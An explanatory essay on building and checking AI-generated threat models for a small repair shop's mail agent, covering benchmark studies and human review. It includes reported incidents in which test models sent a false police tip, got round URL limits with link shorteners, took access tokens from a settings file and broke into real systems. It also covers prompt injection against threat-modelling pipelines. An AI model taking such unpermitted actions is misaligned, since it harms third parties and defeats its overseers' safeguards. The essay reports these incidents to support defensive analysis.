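When the stranger writes to the repair shop and asks for the last ten bookings, the graph links that mail to the model's decision, then to the lookup, the ten bookings and the outgoing mail. An audit rule picks out an anomaly (here, an instruction inside a customer's mail) and checks whether it came from a suspicious source. It then checks whether the instruction carried into later steps and changed what the agent did. The rule reports a violation only if all three conditions hold.

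If the agent ignores the stranger's instruction, there is no violation. That makes sense for investigating an incident, but a threat model should still record that the instruction reached the language model, because the next version of the language model might obey it. It is also hard to show that the instruction changed anything, since the agent might have looked up the bookings for another reason. Running the agent again without the instruction would give better evidence, but it would take several runs because the same input doesn't always produce the same actions.

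*Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (2026) adds a second graph that describes what the agent should do. Before the run, a planning model takes the user's task and the list of tools and predicts the shortest sequence of tool calls for the task. For security-relevant arguments, it specifies where the value may come from. At the repair shop, an email's recipient might have to come from the booking, never from the text of an incoming message. If a step's outcome could change the plan, the planner lists the tools the agent may use next.

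These argument rules suggest that facts like "a stranger's text can determine who receives the mail" are useful because they describe an attack step, whereas "the agent can send mail" is true of almost every mail agent. The model that updates the graph of the actual run has instructions to skip observations without risk-relevant information and to keep its changes small. This saves work, but it means the model determines what counts as a risk while reading, and it might skip the first door code that a customer writes in the notes box.

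A trace also can't show which permissions an agent should have. *PRISM* (2026) criticises older methods that derive access rights from past records, because they reproduce the record without checking whether anyone needed each permission. If the mail agent once opened the staff rota for no good reason, such a method could list the rota as something the agent needs. The threat model should record that the agent can open the rota, and a person should decide whether to allow it.

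### What 300 uneventful runs prove

A single £80 refund that Dana never approved proves that the agent could issue large refunds without approval that day. A month with no such refund doesn't prove that it couldn't, because there may have been no customer who asked for a large refund.

It is possible to calculate how much the uneventful runs are worth. If an action happens with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of never seeing it in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 1% and n = 300:

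0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

So if the true rate were 1%, there would be slightly less than a 5% chance of 300 runs without a single occurrence, and a higher rate would make that even less likely. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives the 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 300 runs this is 0.99%. A handy approximation is 3/n.

A 1% rate is still worrying for a busy agent. If the repair shop's agent answers 40 mails a day, it completes 300 runs in about a week, and a 1% rate would mean an unapproved large refund every two or three days. Lowering the bound to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 runs without such a refund, or two years. The supplier will probably have replaced the model by then, and the count must restart with each new version.

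The calculation also assumes that the people or programs reading the traces would notice the action whenever it occurred. If they catch only half of the occurrences, the bound doubles to about 2%. It assumes that the runs are independent too, and the shop learns much less from 300 runs in which customers ask the same three questions than from 300 varied ones.

The bound also applies only to conditions like those in the sample, and an attacker chooses different ones. The shop's 300 customers wrote about brakes and collection times, and none of them tried twenty wordings of a request for a refund they weren't owed. The agent might refuse all twenty or grant half of them, and the 300 runs don't show which. An attacker can also keep trying, and if a mail works once in 100 attempts on average, sending it 300 times gives about a 95% chance of at least one success.

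A threat model should not treat an action as impossible just because the agent was never observed taking it. It can record "no refund above £50 in 300 runs, 3 to 10 March, ordinary customer mail", with the model version, and keep treating the attack step as possible. To rule out the step, the shop needs evidence that the action is impossible, such as a setting at the payment company that rejects larger refunds whatever the agent sends.

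### A false tip to the police

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic, which makes Claude, was running an automated test in which the model made up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carried them out. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms in general. Whoever wrote them probably didn't anticipate that the model would come across a police tip form.

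The tip reported seeing someone who matched "the description", but the page described no suspect. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* adds that Claude left the optional name and contact fields blank. The transcript was detailed enough for Anthropic to judge that Claude seemed to be producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone.

But Anthropic found the submission only on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. The tip had gone to spam, and investigators never received it. The delay came from how Anthropic reviewed its records. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, writes that the review behind most of the findings began in July with cybersecurity tests. Anthropic first looked for incidents as serious as the break-ins it had already disclosed, and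 only later for milder ones.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the false tip with other cases, all of which Anthropic considers to have had minimal impact. In several of them, a model got around something that a threat model might have listed as a defence. Anthropic limits the length of web addresses in some of its tools for fetching pages, partly to block injection attacks, and several models got around the limit with free link shorteners. One of those models, Claude Mythos 5, also took working access tokens from a settings file that a local government's map sends to browsers, and used them to query the map's server directly. One trace of each workaround is enough to correct a threat model that lists the address limit and the tokens as defences.

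As Rijo points out, the report gives no incident counts, transcript counts or rates. It is therefore evidence of what these models can do, but it can't be used to estimate how often they do it.

The earlier break-ins show how an assumption about a system can also narrow the search for evidence against that assumption. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. In the tests, Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet, so this assumed defence did not exist. Anthropic began reviewing transcripts on 23 July and found three incidents, the earliest from April. The review covered about 141,000 transcripts in which the company believed Claude could have had internet access. It missed a set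 in which Claude also had access, and Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, only after staff noticed the gap in August.

The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%, for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses. Claude reviewed these and found the same four incidents and no others as serious. A team with a threat model could use the same method routinely. For each defence on the list, a program that needs little compute would search every trace for events that the defence should make impossible, and a language model would read only the matches. For example, if the threat model lists the agent as having no internet access, any outside address in a trace is worth checking.

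### When an attacker wrote the source

A stranger's mail to the repair shop ends up in the agent's trace, which a language model later reads to update the threat model. If the mail contains text aimed at the language model, the stranger may be able to influence the threat model without having access to it. Bazinska and colleagues list websites, documents, local files and tool definitions among the places where attackers can put such text. A program that builds a threat model reads the same kinds of material, so it is also a target for prompt injection.

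An attacker could use this to plant a defence that doesn't exist, or to waste the reviewers' time with a flood of false threats.

The pipeline should treat everything it reads as data. It can mark where each source text begins and ends and tell the model not to follow instructions inside, but this only lowers the risk because models don't reliably separate instructions from data. Giving the model that reads the traces no tools helps more, because it then can't send mail or edit files even if an attacker misleads it. If a fact depends only on the name of a tool or the time of a call, a script can extract it without showing the model any free text.

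A strict schema limits what a misled model can pass on. If the model can output only a known agent, a known relation and a known tool, it can't send a paragraph of instructions to the next program, though it can still send a false fact in the correct format.

For this reason, a pipeline should require more evidence to lower a risk than to raise one. One trace is enough to add "the agent can send booking details to outsiders". To add "a filter removes booking details from outgoing mail", the pipeline should require a source that the attacker couldn't have written, such as the filter's configuration or a confirmation from someone at the shop. ACaM similarly lets a model raise a secrecy label but not lower one. The sources must also be independent, so three log entries that quote the same mail count as one.

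Even structured records can contain text written by an attacker. *Pincer* (2026) describes a system that decides which files an agent may open, partly from logs of what the agent opened for earlier requests. For example, a log entry might pair a request to summarise tax documents with two files from the tax folder. The system treats file names and paths as untrusted unless the user explicitly approved them, because an attacker may have chosen the names.

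OntoLogX has a related weakness because it reuses its own graphs as examples. If an attacker's text distorts one graph, the program may retrieve that graph for similar log lines and repeat the error. Using only hand-made examples would prevent this, and doing so lowered Sonnet 4's F1 by only 0.01.

### The privacy cost of keeping traces

The traces that show whether customer details leave the shop also contain those details. They include customers' mail, phone numbers and sometimes door codes, copied from a database the shop had taken care to protect. The threat model should therefore include the trace store as a new data store and list who can read it.

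Deleting traces quickly reduces the harm from a leak, but it also destroys evidence. If Anthropic had deleted its transcripts after 30 days, it could not have found the false tip after 72 days or the January break-in after about seven months.

Aggregation protects people better but removes the rare incidents that matter most to a threat model. When Anthropic let outside researchers study how people use Claude, the researchers received only aggregated results. Anthropic drops any group from these results that has too few conversations or accounts. This is sensible for a study of common uses, but it would exclude a single false police tip.

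A small company could extract facts every night and delete the text of the messages after a few months, keeping only tool names, times, kinds of data and whether each call succeeded. The remaining records would still show that the agent mailed a phone number to an outside address on 9 March, but not the number itself. But nobody could check that fact against the original messages or search them for kinds of attack discovered later.

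## How good machine-generated threat lists are

Nobody can write a complete answer key for scoring machine-generated threat lists, because no real system comes with a complete list of its threats. People can check individual facts about a system, so Santra and colleagues were able to fill in an answer key for those by hand. They reported that a language model working alone scored between 0.67 and 0.90 on each of their ten unmodified agents.

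It is also unclear what counts as one threat. For the repair shop, one analyst might write a single entry, "a stranger's mail makes the agent reveal bookings". Another might write four, one each for names, phone numbers, collection dates and door codes. A tool that mentions only the phone numbers would probably get full marks against the first list and a quarter against the second.

Researchers compare generated threats with, for example, a list written by people, a set of flaws already known to be in the system, or assessments by other language models. Two studies of similar tools can reach almost opposite conclusions because they use different comparisons.

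### Lists written by people

*A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025) compared 56 threat models from six LLM-based tools with four human baselines that represented both novices and experts. The threat models covered two applications with biometric authentication. The generated threats somewhat resembled the human ones, but the tools performed poorly, especially at finding expert-level threats.

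At the repair shop, a beginner could identify the threat of someone changing the booking number in the web address, because it is on every checklist. It takes more thought to see that the bookings database has become a list of addresses and door codes because of what people enter in the notes box. Tools that find only the first kind of threat save an expert some typing but don't replace the expert.

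Comparing 56 threat models with four baselines by hand would take weeks, so a program did the matching. It turned each threat into a vector and paired threats with similar meanings. This treats every tool alike, but it can make false matches and miss real ones. "A stranger reads another customer's booking" and "an employee reads another customer's booking" are nearly the same sentence, yet they need different defences. Two descriptions of the same attack may also share hardly any words.

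Human-written threat lists can also be incomplete. *Extracting Threats from System Descriptions with LLMs* (2025) tested o1, o3 and Sonnet, working either alone or as two cooperating agents, on 24 system descriptions with 745 known threats, or about 31 per system. The models found some plausible threats that were missing from the reference lists, which strict scoring would count as mistakes. The study still concluded that the output lacked the depth and reliability of experts' threat models.

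Some researchers save experts' time by using another program's output as the reference. *ThreatModeling-LLM* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) treats the threats that Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool listed for 50 banking systems as the correct answers. A model therefore scores higher the more closely it matches the tool's list, even where the tool missed threats. The study's best-known result, a rise in accuracy from 0.36 to 0.69, is for the codes of recommended defences, not the threats.

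### Flaws that are known to exist

Adamov and colleagues wanted a yardstick that did not depend on what an expert happened to think of. They used two applications that other people had filled with flaws for security training: AzureGoat, a cloud application with 7 known vulnerabilities, and VulnBank, an imitation bank with 63, including 10 in its AI customer support. The measure was coverage:

coverage = known vulnerabilities that the list covers / all known vulnerabilities

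ThreMoLIA (running on GPT-5) and Microsoft's tool received the same diagrams and descriptions. For VulnBank, ThreMoLIA then received more project documentation in two steps.

| Application and input | ThreMoLIA | Microsoft's tool |
|---|---|---|
| AzureGoat | 7 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| VulnBank, no further documentation | 46 of 63 | 35 of 63 |
| VulnBank, one addition | 54 of 63 | |
| VulnBank, two additions | 52 of 63 | |
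| VulnBank, the last two lists merged | 58 of 63 | |

ThreMoLIA found 65 of 70 vulnerabilities (93%), while Microsoft's tool found 39 (56%). In AzureGoat, Microsoft's tool missed flaws including one that lets a user open other people's records by changing an identifier, like the booking number in the repair shop example.

The total of 65 includes the merged list, so ThreMoLIA had two attempts at VulnBank while Microsoft's tool had one. With the best single configuration, the total is 61, or 87%. The team also ran each configuration three times and "aggregated" the results without explaining how. If they pooled everything the runs found, every ThreMoLIA figure reflects at least three attempts.

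The AI flaws account for part of ThreMoLIA's lead over Microsoft's tool. ThreMoLIA covered all 10 of them with the help of threat catalogues written for AI systems, while Microsoft's tool covered none. ThreMoLIA also leads on the other 53 flaws, of which its merged list covers 48 and Microsoft's tool covers 35.

The second addition of documentation lowered coverage from 54 vulnerabilities to 52. If the merged list of 58 simply combines the other two, they had 48 vulnerabilities in common, and the second list missed six that the first had covered and added four new ones. Replacing the first list with the second would then have lost six entries about real flaws. Chance may explain much of this difference, or the extra text may have drawn the model's attention elsewhere.

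The standard for coverage was also generous, because an expert marked a vulnerability as covered if at least one threat described it or the condition that makes it exploitable. The tools never saw the code, so they couldn't tell whether the programmers had made a particular mistake. "An attacker could insert database commands through the login form" would count as covering a vulnerability in VulnBank, but it would look equally reasonable for a bank whose programmers had prevented that attack. Coverage therefore shows whether a list names the right kinds of flaw, which is useful while a system is still being designed and there is no code to check.

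Training applications are full of standard flaws because they are built to teach people about them. A fixed checklist of common web and AI flaws might therefore also score quite well, and would have been a useful third method to compare. GPT-5 may also have seen both applications in its training data. Adamov and colleagues renamed them to make them harder to recognise, but a model might still recognise an application from its structure.

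Larger collections of this kind take a lot of work. *ACSE-Eval* (Munshi, 2025) contains 100 deployments on Amazon's cloud with documented vulnerabilities. *Mansplaining your threat model, as a service*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, estimates that creating it took a person-year or more.

### Why the two results can both be true

Adamov and colleagues checked whether a tool's list mentioned certain flaws, and the tool found 93% of the vulnerabilities. Mollaeefar and colleagues instead checked whether lists from a group of tools resembled what people had written, and the tools performed poorly. These results don't necessarily conflict, because a long list can do well on the first test by mentioning nearly everything. Extra entries don't lower its score.

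The scoring also differed. An expert who accepts any threat that describes an enabling condition will find more matches than a program that compares sentences. The applications may also have differed in difficulty. VulnBank contains many flaws commonly taught in security courses, while biometric systems raise more unusual questions, such as what a thief can do with a stored description of someone's face.

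The software also differed. ThreMoLIA used GPT-5, threat catalogues and extra documentation, while some of the six tools probably used older models with less preparation. Mollaeefar and colleagues attribute the differences between tools about equally to prompting and to the models' reasoning ability, so both could have helped ThreMoLIA.

It is unclear how much each of these differences contributed, because the studies differed in all of them at once. An experiment could score ThreMoLIA's list for VulnBank against an expert's threat model of VulnBank. If the list scored well against VulnBank's flaws but badly against the expert's model, the main explanation would be what the lists were scored against.

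### How many entries are false

Adamov and colleagues do not report precision, the share of generated threats that are correct. They say a threat with no matching flaw may still be valid, because there is no limit to how many threats a system can have. Their reasoning is fair, but without a precision figure, users can't tell how much of the list is worth reading.

The blog post *Threat Modeling with LLMs* (2026) reports precision and coverage from unpublished work at Carnegie Mellon University (CMU). The author built a tool that asks the developer questions, determines when it has enough detail, and then looks for threats, including chains that run through several components. A person checks its interpretation. The author tested the tool on one sample application with Gemini 2.5 Pro and compared it with STRIDE GPT and simpler versions of the tool. The last column below, which is not in the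 post, gives the smallest whole numbers that fit the post's figures.

| Method | Precision | Coverage | Matching entries that would fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full tool | 0.46 | 0.86 | 6 of 13 |
| STRIDE GPT | 0.14 | 0.43 | 3 of 21 |
| Generated context and interview | 0.75 | 0.43 | 3 of 4 |
| Generated context only | 0.67 | 0.29 | 2 of 3 |
| Interview only | 0.33 | 0.14 | 1 of 3 |

All the coverage figures are multiples of one seventh, so the reference list probably had only seven general threats. The full tool found six of them and listed seven other entries that matched none. These extra entries might be inventions, repeats, or real threats missing from the reference list, but all of them count as errors in the precision figure. The simpler versions look precise mainly because they listed few entries.

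According to the author, the main problem was invented context. Given a short description, models confidently fill in the rest of the architecture and then find threats to it. The same problem added a protected vault to Gehrig's flight-booking example, but here an invented component produces an invented threat. The author also warns that the sample is too small for the data to mean anything. The 0.14 is therefore too unreliable to use in a budget, but a coverage of 0.86 with a precision of 0.46 does show that a generated list can include nearly everything on the reference list while more than half of its entries match nothing there.

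### Marks from other language models

Other researchers leave the scoring to language models, which can mark thousands of items overnight. *THREATFOREST* (Leo, Dykyi and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool from Amazon's cloud business that reads an application's source code and lists threats and defences. The tool also draws an attack tree for each threat, which breaks the attacker's goal into steps, and labels the steps with techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods.

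ThreatForest was tested on seven sample applications with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Three model raters graded every item. One was told to be critical, one to penalise anything that didn't fit the application, and one to look for omissions and invented content. A fourth model started from the middle of their three grades and could confirm it, or lower it if it could point to a specific defect. The five grades run from unacceptable (0) through acceptable (0.5) and good (0.75) to excellent (1). Technique labels are graded only as right or wrong.

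For comparison, the team asked the same model to do the whole job in a single conversation, without the ten-stage pipeline.

| | ThreatForest | Single conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Threat statements | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Attack trees | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Technique labels | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| Defences | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Attack steps per application | 240 | 87 |
| Average cost | $7.78 | $1.33 |

A grade of 0.63 means that the average threat statement fell about halfway between acceptable and good, not that 63% of the threats were real. The simpler method, a single conversation, produced better threat statements for a sixth of the price, but it produced far fewer attack steps, and the depth of its trees varied more between applications. Someone who wants a short list to discuss in a meeting would probably prefer it.

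The technique labels did badly because ThreatForest chose them by comparing vectors from a text model trained on security writing. The panel judged only 29% of them to be defensible matches, compared with 63% for the single conversation, in which the language model named the techniques itself. This casts some doubt on the automatic matching that Mollaeefar and colleagues used. Choosing among hundreds of techniques is harder than pairing two threat lists, so their error rate may well be much lower, but some of the low performance they report could come from threats that the program failed to pair.

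The panel's raters judged the threats against the same summary of the application that ThreatForest had used to write them, and they could not check that summary against the code. If it omitted a database, ThreatForest would miss the threats to that database, and the raters would have no reason to notice.

Leo and colleagues checked the panel against a judge from a different family of models. The two gave exactly the same grade only about half the time, but were within one grade 97.6% of the time. Agreement that close is easy to reach on a five-grade scale when most grades are near the middle. The second judge gave higher grades than the panel, so the panel doesn't seem to overrate the tool, though both could still miss the same things. Human experts can review the panel's grades, but the published figures don't depend on that review.

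The study did not measure how often ThreatForest invents threats. It scored threat statements for fabricated content, but averaged that score with others for relevance, completeness and other qualities. Technical accuracy scored only 0.59, partly because some threats mentioned components that were not in the summary. ThreatForest uses a program to check that each threat refers to known components, but a threat that names a real database could pass even if it also names a firewall that doesn't exist.

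Each of the seven applications also received exactly 12 threats, although the number of attack steps ranged from 116 to 333. The systems are unlikely to have 12 threats each, so the number probably comes from the prompt or from the model's tendency to produce lists of that length. The model may therefore be able to identify more threats than it lists.

When a language model grades threat lists against a human-made one, gaps in the human list can also distort the scores. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Large Language Models in Automated Threat Modeling* (Batista, 2025) used a language model to compare STRIDE GPT's output with one handmade reference threat model of a research institute's application. The judge scored the output from 1 to 5 for consistency, plausibility, and coverage of targets, weaknesses and attacks. It judged even plausibility by comparison with the reference, so a real threat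 that Batista had missed could be marked implausible. No combination of the three models and four prompts tested came close to the reference in all six STRIDE categories.

### Putting threats under the right heading

Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2026), in *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models*, avoided the problem of the missing list by testing a narrower skill. They gave models six known threats to 5G mobile networks and asked which of the six STRIDE categories each threat belonged to. This makes 36 yes-or-no answers, 14 of which should be yes.

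The eight models were small, with one to eight billion parameters, and all belonged to the Llama 3 family or derived from it. The main score was F1, reduced in proportion to the share of unusable answers. When the models always output their most likely next word, the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored highest, at 0.69, with a few worked examples in the prompt. Extra training on telecoms or security texts did not reliably help.

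Only three of the 26 set-ups had a higher F1 score than a program that ticked all 36 boxes would get. Such a program would have a precision of 14/36 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.56. The smallest model nearly did the same in one set-up, where it ticked 29 of the 30 boxes in its usable answers.

The test gives little evidence about the large models that most threat modelling tools use. It is more relevant to a company that wants to run a small model on its own machines to keep its designs in-house. Even for that company, putting a threat under the wrong heading does less harm than missing it. If the theft of the bookings appears under tampering instead of information disclosure, someone can still read it and fix the problem.

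### Newer models and small changes of wording

The newest model in these tests is Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so the scores probably understate what a team could get with a model from the second half of 2026. Batista found that Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote less detailed threat models than the newer Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5. The CMU tool's creator now expects an ordinary coding agent to match or beat the tool, because the agent can read the repository instead of interviewing a developer. ThreatForest gives this some support, since its single-conversation version did well without most of the pipeline. But a coding agent still can't learn from the repository what the payment company's settings allow.

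Human reference lists also become less suitable for scoring models as the models improve, because they find more real threats that the experts missed, and these count as errors. Researchers would then need people to judge each unmatched entry, which is the slow work that the reference list was supposed to avoid.

Shostack is more sceptical, and doubts that good benchmark scores mean a model will do well in real use. A person who answers exam questions correctly usually understands the subject, because people who don't understand it tend to make predictable mistakes. A language model may fail in ways that the exam's designers never thought to test. He borrows this argument from research on "Potemkin understanding". In *Claude Opus 4.7 and Threat Modeling*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, he says that a credible-looking answer beginning with "Assets at risk" and "Likely attackers" is a bad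 threat model. This is his opinion of one answer, not a measurement, but he has read a lot of threat models.

Differences in wording can also keep a team from matching a published score on its own system. When Shostack welcomed another benchmark, TM-Bench, in March 2025, he noted that very small changes in the text strongly affect a language model's output. Leo and colleagues likewise cite Munshi's benchmark as evidence that performance varies a lot with the prompt. Before relying on a tool, a team could run it several times on a system it knows well, rewording the description slightly each time, and see which threats appear in only some of the runs.

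### True threats that help nobody

A threat description can be correct but useless. "An attacker could steal a user's password" is true of nearly every system with passwords, and a developer learns nothing from it about what to change. *On the usefulness of LLM-generated threat descriptions*, by Verreydt, Van Landuyt and colleagues, defines a useful description as actionable, motivated and instantiated. An actionable description identifies the design flaw and proposes a defence, a motivated one explains why the threat matters, and an instantiated one is written for the system in question.

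Language models have an advantage over older tools because they can describe threats more specifically. A traditional program applies a template and reports that "User can be spoofed". For the same kind of system, a language model described an attacker who holds up a good photograph or video of the owner to get past the face recognition. A developer can act on that description, for example by adding a check that the camera sees a live person.

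But models also repeat common security advice mechanically. In one of Verreydt and colleagues' examples, ChatGPT warned that attackers might repeatedly try different face data, and recommended limiting the number of attempts. STRIDE GPT listed a defence as a threat when it wrote that the system should "log all successful and failed authentication attempts".

A useful entry describes how an attack would work on the particular system. "An attacker could tamper with the bookings database" names a real component, but anyone could write it without knowing the shop. A more useful entry is "a customer asks by mail for a £50 refund three times, and the agent pays each time because the limit applies to each refund separately". Dana can test for this, and could fix it with a limit per customer. An entry is too general if it would be just as true with another company's name in it.

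Vaguer entries can even score higher on the usual measures. Under Adamov and colleagues' rule, one broad entry about missing input checks might cover several planted flaws because it describes the condition behind all of them, while a precise entry would cover only one. A developer who tuned a tool only for coverage might therefore end up with longer and more general lists.

Batista tried to steer the model away from generic threats with a prompt that listed examples of them to avoid. Combined with step-by-step instructions, this prompt gave the best results in most STRIDE categories. The judge compared the output with the reference threat model, so this isn't direct evidence that developers found the output more useful. Verreydt and colleagues list users' opinions of usefulness as a question for future work.

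The usefulness of generic entries depends on who reads the list. An experienced security team will skip them, and may miss a good entry among them. Shostack fears tedious output that no one wants to read, but he also points out that the alternative may be no threat model, or one made by people without training. An untrained team may never have thought of limiting login attempts, and would benefit from a generic entry that suggests it.

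## What human review catches and misses

A team will usually want someone to approve the facts or whole threats a language model proposes before they go into the threat model. To validate a proposed fact, a reviewer has to decide whether it is true, whether it matters to any attack, and whether the cited evidence supports it. The reviewer also has to know enough to make these judgments.

Suppose a pipeline proposes "the payment company blocks unapproved refunds above £50" and quotes the design document's line about refunds, which doesn't mention the payment company. A developer who has never logged in to the shop's payment account can't tell whether the limit exists, so the review form needs an "I don't know" button. If the only choices are "approve" and "reject", a busy developer will probably approve anything that sounds sensible.

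Even if the limit does exist, the reviewer should replace the quotation with the payment company's setting, because the limit can change without anyone updating the quoted document.

### Who can check which fact

| Proposed fact | Who can check it | How |
|---|---|---|
| The refund tool sends requests straight to the payment company | The developer who maintains the agent | Read the code |
| The payment company rejects refunds above £50 | The operator who runs the payment account | Look at the setting, or try a £51 refund in a test account |
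| The contractor who left in the spring can't log in any more | The operator | Look at the list of accounts |
| Dana approves large refunds | Dana | Ask her, then compare her answer with the refund records |
| The notes box contains door codes | Staff who read the bookings | Look at recent bookings |
| The filter on incoming mail is good enough to rely on | A security analyst | Try to get past it |

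At a small company, one person may have several of these roles. The split still helps, because a developer who knows what the code does can still be wrong about whether it is secure. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), 44 professional developers wrote code for security tasks with and without GitHub Copilot. None produced a fully secure program in either case, and many didn't notice that their programs were insecure. Although they were writing code rather than reviewing it, the result is a reason to ask developers what a filter does and let an analyst decide whether that is enough.

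Asking someone to review a claim outside their expertise can also make them more likely to approve it when it's wrong. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025), people did cybersecurity tasks with a language model, and those who lacked confidence in their own knowledge tended to default to the model's suggestions.

### Experiments with bogus threats

Winnie Mbaka and Katja Tuma, of the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, have tested how well people validate threats when some are real and others invented. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2024) is a registered report, which means they published the plan before running the main experiment. It includes a pilot in which 41 master's students had four and a half hours of training and then judged threats in two scenarios. One was about updating code on GitHub, and the other about deploying software on Kubernetes,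 a system for running programs in containers. Each scenario had five real threats and five invented ones.

All the students had written descriptions to work from. Some also had a data flow diagram (DFD), some had to ask ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) for advice, and some had the diagram and also had to ask ChatGPT. The last column below is the sum of the real threats that students accepted and the bogus ones they rejected.

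| Extra material | Real threats accepted (of 10) | Bogus threats accepted (of 10) | Correct verdicts (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 | 3.1 | 14.3 |
| DFD | 6.0 | 3.5 | 12.5 |
| ChatGPT | 9.4 | 4.7 | 14.7 |
| DFD and ChatGPT | 8.1 | 7.4 | 10.7 |

The students with the most material did barely better than someone who accepted every threat without reading it, who would get 10 verdicts right. ChatGPT seems mainly to have made students more willing to accept threats. Averaged over the two groups that used it, students accepted about two more real threats and nearly three more bogus ones than the others did. All 21 students who used ChatGPT took its first answer, and only 2 of them had any hands-on security experience.

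The advice itself tended towards calling threats realistic. In another pilot, *New experimental design to capture bias using LLM to validate security threats* (2024), ChatGPT rated bogus threats as realistic even when the stated assumptions ruled them out. A current model would very likely give better advice than GPT-3.5 Turbo, but that wouldn't make novices more likely to question it.

Each group had about ten students, so chance could explain much of these differences. The answer key is also debatable in places. For example, a threat in which an attacker without an account submits code to the repository is marked bogus in the key because GitHub lets owners protect their branches. Owners have to set up that protection, so the explanation holds only if the owners of this repository had done so.

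A bias towards yes mostly wastes time when the proposals are threats, but it is dangerous when they are defences.

The DFD didn't help in the pilot. Students who had one accepted somewhat fewer real threats, and Mbaka and Tuma found no significant effect on the other measures. *Assessing the usefulness of Data Flow Diagrams for validating security threats* (Mbaka, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment, in which 98 students in two countries validated a mixture of real and fabricated threats. Adding a DFD to a sequence diagram, which shows the order of messages between a system's parts, also had no significant effect on how well they did, although the students thought the DFD was useful.

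Mbaka (2025) presented the main experiment's results at a workshop in Venice under the title "Less is more". Some extra material was no better than none, and more was no better than some. DFDs and language models were equivalent. The slides give no figures, omit the number of participants, and don't show whether they were the practitioners specified in the 2024 plan. "Equivalent" should mean that the difference was smaller than a margin chosen in advance, but without knowing that margin, it is hard to tell how much the result rules out. It would be premature to stop giving reviewers diagrams because of these results.

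Another experiment found a large benefit from diagrams. In *How Dataflow Diagrams Impact Software Security Analysis*, Schneider, Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues (2024) gave 24 master's students the source code of an application and six questions about it, such as whether certain connections were encrypted. The students averaged 6.75 points out of 9 with a dataflow diagram and 4.79 without one, and took about the same time either way.

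These results are compatible because the tasks were different. Schneider's students answered questions about the system, and the diagram often contained the answer. Mbaka's students had to judge whether an attack was realistic, which they couldn't tell from a diagram. So a diagram probably helps more with checking facts about a system than with judging threats. But Schneider's diagrams were correct. If a language model had drawn them and got an arrow wrong, some students would presumably have copied the mistake.

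### Following the draft

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises older research on automation bias, which distinguishes following wrong advice, as the students with ChatGPT did, from missing problems that the tool didn't flag. An experiment on code review shows how common the second error can be.

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, planted 48 problems, ranging from duplicated code to logic bugs, in 12 small programs. They collected 72 reviews from 29 developers, nearly all working professionals. The developers wrote a third of the reviews from scratch and started another third from a GPT-4 review, which on average mentioned 42% of the planted problems.

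Developers who were given GPT-4's review and developers who started without one both found a median of 50% of the planted problems. Those with the review kept 89% of the issues it raised, but they mostly looked at the lines it had commented on and found few of the planted problems it had missed. As a group, they commented on 371 different lines, compared with 484 for those without the review. They were also no faster or more confident.

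For the remaining reviews, Tufano and colleagues gave developers a draft that listed every planted problem and told them a machine had produced it. The developers usually kept the whole list. In both conditions, then, the finished review contained roughly what the draft did. If people treat a drafted threat model the same way, its completeness will depend mostly on the language model.

More recent studies found less of a problem with people following wrong advice. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people saw an AI's recommendations while checking court cases against a list of legal requirements. They accepted some wrong recommendations but caught most of them, and they gained more from the correct recommendations than they lost from the wrong ones. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answering questions were misled by AI advice in only 1.7% of the cases where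 they had started with the right answer. They ignored correct advice more often, in 3.9% of the cases where it could have helped.

But the same study found that teams did much worse when something seemed to confirm an error. When several AIs gave the same wrong answer, teams abandoned a correct one more than 10% of the time. When one AI gave the same wrong answer as the team, the team passed up correct advice 64.5% of the time. This could easily happen with a threat model. Dana remembers that the agent can refund up to £50 because she wrote the design document, and the language model outputs £50 because it was given the same document. Her memory and the model's output appear to confirm each other, but both are wrong if a developer raised the limit last month.

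*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) studied an AI assistant for 14 months in a university's security operations centre, where analysts investigate alerts. When the assistant presented its results in an easily verified form, analysts overwhelmingly used them in their reports. This high adoption rate shows that analysts found the assistant useful, but it could mean either that the output was good or that they had stopped checking it.

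None of these experiments had experienced security analysts check proposed facts about a system they knew. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) similarly notes that there is little evidence on how long-term use of AI affects experienced engineers' ability to audit code. Experienced analysts may well do better than students, but they would still find it hard to notice what a draft leaves out.

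### Why approval can't repair omissions

In a hypothetical example, 210 facts matter to a system's security. A language model proposes 200 statements, of which 190 are among those facts and 10 are false. A careful reviewer checks the list and rejects 7 of the false statements and none of the true ones. The reviewed list still contains 3 false statements and lacks the 20 facts that the model never proposed.

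| | Before review | After review | After a perfect review |
|---|---|---|---|
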